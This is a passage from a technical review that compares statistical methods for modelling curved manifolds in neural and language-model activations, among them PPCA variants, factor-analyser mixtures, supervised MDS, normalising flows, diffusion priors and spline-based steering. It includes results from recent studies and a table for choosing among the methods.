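2. Express the data points' offsets from the landmarks in the local axes, and average the products of these offsets into a matrix. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this matrix give W and the noise variance, just as those of the covariance matrix do in PPCA. This step also updates the share of the data at each landmark.

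Each data point gets a probability distribution over landmarks. Unlike the Gaussian posterior of the usual Bayesian GPLVM, this distribution can have two peaks when an activation could belong to either of two stretches of the curve.

The main test used head-direction neurons from six mice, with 15,000 time bins per mouse reduced to ten dimensions. PGPCA's average log density per held-out bin was 1.8 to 4.7 higher than PPCA's. Using axes that turn with the curve instead of fixed axes raised it by a further 0.02 to 0.34. That gain is small, but it appeared in all six mice. This consistency is better evidence than the paper's significance tests on single time bins, because neighbouring bins are not independent. Fitting 12,000 bins took about 13 minutes on a desktop computer.

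Axes that turn with the curve can describe noise along the tangent, the kind that made the GPLVM's error bars far too narrow on the noisy circle. But this noise may still be undetectable from the data. An activation displaced by 0.2 along the tangent is only 0.02 outside the circle, less than the 0.05 of radial noise in that example. It therefore looks much like an activation at a different angle.

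PGPCA also doesn't estimate uncertainty in the mapping. If data were missing from a quarter of the circle, the fitted curve would cross the gap with no indication that data were missing there. Since the tour through the cluster centres always returns to its start, this procedure produces a loop even from an open curve.

### Tiling activation space with flat pieces

A mixture of factor analysers replaces the curve with many local Gaussians. Gaussian k has a centre μₖ and a covariance WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Wₖ contains a few local directions and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances shared by all the Gaussians. Ten Gaussians would approximate the noisy circle fairly well, because a straight segment that covers 36 degrees departs from the circle by at most 0.05, or half the noise.

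*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted such mixtures to activations from general text, rather than to activations for one quantity. Each fit used 100 million activations from Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B, and had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 pieces with ten local directions each. The largest fit to Llama has about 1.4 billion numbers in its centres and local directions. Some pieces covered a single word, such as "National", in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme, such as film genres.

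Larger concepts often spanned several pieces. The researchers asked a language model whether each of 670 pieces shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. Of these pieces, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three.

They also tested whether the pieces isolate information that the network uses. In one benchmark, a method must find the part of an activation that determines an entity's continent, so that replacing this part changes the model's answer. On Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for a sparse autoencoder and 84.2% for the best supervised method. Using only the centres worked equally well. On a multiple-choice benchmark, where the relevant variable is the position of the correct answer, using only the centres cut the score from 80% to 39%. The region was therefore enough to determine the continent, but determining the answer's position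 also required coordinates within the region.

These coordinates do not combine into one latent position. Each piece has its own axes, which the analyst can rotate freely, and the model does not record the order of the pieces along a curve. Linking each centre to its nearest neighbours can supply an order but may create false links. The variance of a piece along the curve also combines the length of arc it covers with any noise in that direction.

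### Scoring candidate shapes against labels

When labels are available, an analyst can test named shapes directly. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn each shape into a rule for how far apart two labels should be. For dates on a circle, the distance is

d = 2 sin(πδ),

where δ is the time between the dates as a fraction of a year, taking the shorter way round. For a line, it is the difference between the labels, and for clusters it is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. The method, SMDS, then looks for a linear projection P to three dimensions that minimises

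Σ (|P(yᵢ − yⱼ)|² − d(vᵢ, vⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of activations y with labels v. The score, called stress, is the total squared error in the distances between held-out activations, divided by the total of the squared target distances. Lower is better.

Tiblias and colleagues tried seven shapes on prompts about time, in models from three families, and recovered more than 60,000 manifolds. Dates generally fitted a circle best, while durations fitted a line on a logarithmic scale, although the durations in the prompts were also spaced logarithmically. The best shape also depended on the question. At the last token of the prompt, dates formed a circle when the task was to identify who did something first, and clusters when it was to identify who was born in spring. Shuffling the labels as a control raised the stress for durations in Llama 3.2 3B from 0.11 to 0.63, so the projection was not simply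 overfitting.

Several shapes often scored almost equally well, and Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may build several valid representations of the same quantity. A single curve with many bends could also explain these ties. Suppose the dates lie on a harmonic circle with three harmonics, and so in six dimensions. Projecting onto the first harmonic gives a perfect circle. The weighted sum

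sin θ − ½ sin 2θ + ⅓ sin 3θ

is also a linear projection, and it accounts for 83% of the variance of a straight line that runs from one end of the year to the other. Low stress therefore shows that a linear projection can produce the shape. It doesn't show that the activations have that shape in the full space.

The researchers also added noise to the first-layer activations at the date or time. Noise in the directions that SMDS found lowered Llama's accuracy even when it affected only two dimensions, whereas noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore uses information in those directions, but the noise would lower accuracy whether that information lay on a circle, a line or separate points.

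### Invertible maps and curvature

A normalising flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function z = g(y) from data to latent coordinates. The latent coordinates have a simple distribution, and the density of a data point follows exactly from

log p(y) = log p_z(g(y)) + log|det ∂g/∂y|.

The likelihood of a normalizing flow includes a determinant that corrects for how much the map between latent and data space stretches volume. A plain flow has as many latent coordinates as data coordinates, and nothing in its training puts the important ones first. Bouss, Nestler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows*, add a second training objective to do this. They keep the first few latent coordinates, set the others to zero, map the result back to the data space, and penalise the error. The first coordinates then describe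 the manifold and the rest describe scatter around it.

They applied this to a recording from a monkey's visual cortex, with 774 channels sampled 100 times a second for 22.7 minutes. The latent distribution was a mixture of Gaussians, which the flow bent into curved pieces. The fit stopped improving at three or four pieces. An ordinary Gaussian mixture, whose pieces are flat ellipsoids, fit worse at every number of pieces up to ten. Two of the four curved pieces matched periods when the monkey's eyes were open or closed, although the training data did not include this information.

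To measure curvature, Bouss and colleagues approximate the inverse map near the centre of each piece by a quadratic function. Let b₁ and b₂ be its first derivatives along two latent coordinates. Let a₁₁, a₂₂ and a₁₂ be its second derivatives, keeping only the parts perpendicular to the manifold. The intrinsic curvature of the surface that the two coordinates span is

(a₁₁·a₂₂ − |a₁₂|²) / (|b₁|²|b₂|² − (b₁·b₂)²).

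Curvature is positive if the surface bends the same way along both coordinates, as a sphere does, and negative if it bends in opposite ways, as a saddle does. Bouss and colleagues found saddle-like pieces, mostly among those less closely tied to the state of the eyes.

The formula doesn't apply to curves, and it treats the fitted map as exact. Second derivatives were by far the least certain part of the GP fit to the noisy circle, so a curvature estimate from a single fitted flow needs a check, such as refitting on resampled data. A flow also can't close a line into a loop, because it is continuous and invertible, so a flow with one main latent coordinate has to cut a circle, as a flat GPLVM does.

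### A diffusion model of activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, make no assumption about shape. They trained a diffusion model, which they call the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and another on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Training mixes a real activation z₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

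z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε,

and teaches a network to predict ε − z₀ from the mixture and t. To generate a new activation, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predictions back to t = 0 in small steps.

Luo and colleagues measured the quality of generated activations by their Fréchet distance from real ones, using 50,000 of each. For the smaller Llama, the largest GLP reached 0.53, compared with 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and 0.22 between two sets of real activations. But this distance depends only on the mean and covariance of each set. Samples from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations would score close to 0.22, even if the real activations lay on a circle with an empty centre. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether a GLP has learned the shape of a manifold.

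The stronger evidence comes from steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output. Adding a large vector often makes the text repetitive or incoherent. Luo and colleagues mixed the altered activation with noise at t = 0.5, then removed the noise with the GLP in 20 steps. In a test with 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, this made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept.

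The correction reduces precision. On a randomly oriented noisy circle, mixing in that much noise would shift an activation along the curve by about 9 degrees, more than the existing position uncertainty of 5.7 degrees. This matters little for steering towards a topic, but it could change a character count. A GLP also has no latent coordinate for specifying a particular value. Better models need much more computation, about 60 times as much to halve the gap between the training loss and its estimated floor.

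### Splines through centroids

The simplest way to get a curve with an explicit coordinate is to average the activations for each label and draw a spline through the averages. A cubic spline consists of cubic polynomials joined so that the slope and second derivative match where they meet. It is the mean curve from GP regression with a particular kernel and known positions, so an analyst could estimate its mapping uncertainty with little extra work.

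Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, used splines to study how Llama 3.1 8B handles questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They took activations from layer 28, reduced them to 64 principal components, averaged them over all prompts with the same answer, and fit a spline through the averages. They fit a second spline through the average output distributions for those answers, using the square root of each probability, which turns a standard distance between distributions into ordinary straight-line distance.

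Distances along the activation spline and the output spline had correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the activations were less correlated with distances along the output spline, at 0.36 to 0.89. Much of this difference comes from the order of the labels. Both splines visit the values in the same order, so distances along them are running totals of steps. Even for seven unrelated states that were all equally far apart in both spaces, distances along the two splines would have a correlation of exactly 1.

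### Moving along the curve and in a straight line

For every pair of values, Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points, either along the spline or along the straight line between the two centroids. Following the spline from Monday to Thursday moved the probability through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, the probability tended to jump between values that were not neighbours, and in some cases unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer of the correct type.

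The researchers used −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) to measure how far each output distribution p was from the nearest distribution q on the output spline, and accumulated this distance along the path. They also ran the test in reverse by choosing a path along the output spline, searching for activations that would produce it, and measuring how closely those activations followed the activation spline.

| Task | Output deviation, along the spline | Output deviation, straight line | R² with the activation spline, recovered path | R² with the activation spline, straight line |
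|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The straight line produced 2.6 to 3 times as much deviation. The reverse test is informative because the search started from outputs and could have found quite different activations. However, its R² measures fit only in the directions in which the activation spline extends, so it does not capture departures in other directions.

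Results were similar for two-dimensional shapes. When Llama processed random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, the researchers could use a fitted surface to change the row without changing the column, and vice versa. In a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley, moving along the curve made the car climb smoothly, while moving along the straight line made it blur and then jump to its destination.

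Sarfati and colleagues had reported the same contrast for Llama's estimate of a mean, where the straight path spread the predicted numbers too widely. They described this intervention for the last layer, where only a normalisation and a linear map separate the activation from the output. If the outputs were exactly normal with a fixed spread, their log probabilities would change linearly with the mean, apart from a constant, so averaging the log probabilities for means of 300 and 700 would give the correct distribution for 500. The excess spread must therefore come from the normalisation or from outputs that are not exactly normal, perhaps in their tails.

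Linear classifiers, each trained to recognise one mean, gave another way to build a path. A straight path between two classifier directions again distorted the output. A smooth path through the whole series of directions kept the spread about right, but only for means between roughly 300 and 500.

### What an intervention adds to a good fit

A statistical fit describes where activations occur, but not what later layers do with them. Two networks could have identical activations along a curve at one layer while only one of them uses the curve, and a GPLVM would fit both equally well. If moving an activation along the curve changes the output in the predicted order, later layers must respond to its position on the curve. If moving it in a straight line between two natural activations does not have the same effect, later layers respond differently to points off the curve.

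Comparing the spline with a straight line does not establish that weekdays lie along a continuous coordinate. A spline from Monday to Thursday passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, which already produce the answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". Even if the seven days had unrelated activations, the spline would pass through each day in order, while the midpoint of the straight line would be closest to Monday and Thursday. The result is therefore compatible with both sides of the dispute over whether weekdays are discrete states.

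Joining neighboring centroids with straight segments would be a useful control, because the path passes through the same centroids without a smooth curve between them. A stronger test would fit the spline with some values left out. If a spline fitted to ages 40, 42 and 44 predicts where 41 and 43 lie, and moving an activation to those points produces those answers, then the curve also captures values it was not fitted to. Sarfati and colleagues did a similar test with their classifiers and found that directions interpolated for an omitted mean resembled those trained on it.

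An intervention can also work at a point the network never reaches by itself, so its success doesn't show that natural activations occur there. A density model such as a GPLVM or PGPCA can show whether they do.

### Choosing a method

The table lists the largest dataset each method was applied to in the studies discussed so far, not the largest it can handle.

| Method | Labels needed | Explicit coordinate | Density | Position uncertainty | Mapping uncertainty | Choice of topology | Largest dataset reported |
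|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPCA | no | flat | Gaussian | same for every activation | no | no | 50,000 simulated points |
| Bayesian GPLVM | no | yes | approximate | yes | yes | through the latent space | 15,000 images |
| PGPCA | no | yes | yes | yes, can have several peaks | no | when fitting the curve | 50,000 simulated points |
| Mixture of factor analysers | no | only within each piece | yes | within and between pieces | no | no | 100 million activations |
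| SMDS | yes | in the projected shape | no | no | no | one distance rule per shape | more than 60,000 separate fits |
| Normalising flow | no | yes | exact | no | no | flat pieces only | about 136,000 time points |
| GLP | no | no | implicit, through samples | no | no | no | 1 billion activations |
| Spline through centroids | yes | yes | no | no | no | open or closed | 81 centroids |

PPCA is the best starting point, and it is enough if the manifold is nearly flat or the analyst only needs angles on a well-covered circle. A Bayesian GPLVM is more useful when there are no reliable labels, the sample is in the hundreds or thousands, and the analyst wants to study gaps in the data or the error in each position. If the curve is already well determined and the analyst wants to know how activations scatter around it, PGPCA is simpler and can represent ambiguous positions.

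SMDS can screen many layers quickly when the analyst has labels and a short list of plausible shapes. A spline is the natural choice for steering towards a particular value if there are enough labelled values to define the curve. A mixture of factor analysers suits a search through a whole layer when the analyst has no particular quantity in mind, and a GLP suits edits that must keep the text fluent. Normalising flows are most useful for the curvature of surfaces, where an exact density and an explicit map are worth the loss of error bars.

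An analyst can also combine these methods. For character counts, SMDS could help choose a layer, and a spline through the 150 centroids could supply the path for steering. A GPLVM fitted to individual activations could then show where that path is poorly determined, which the spline alone cannot show.
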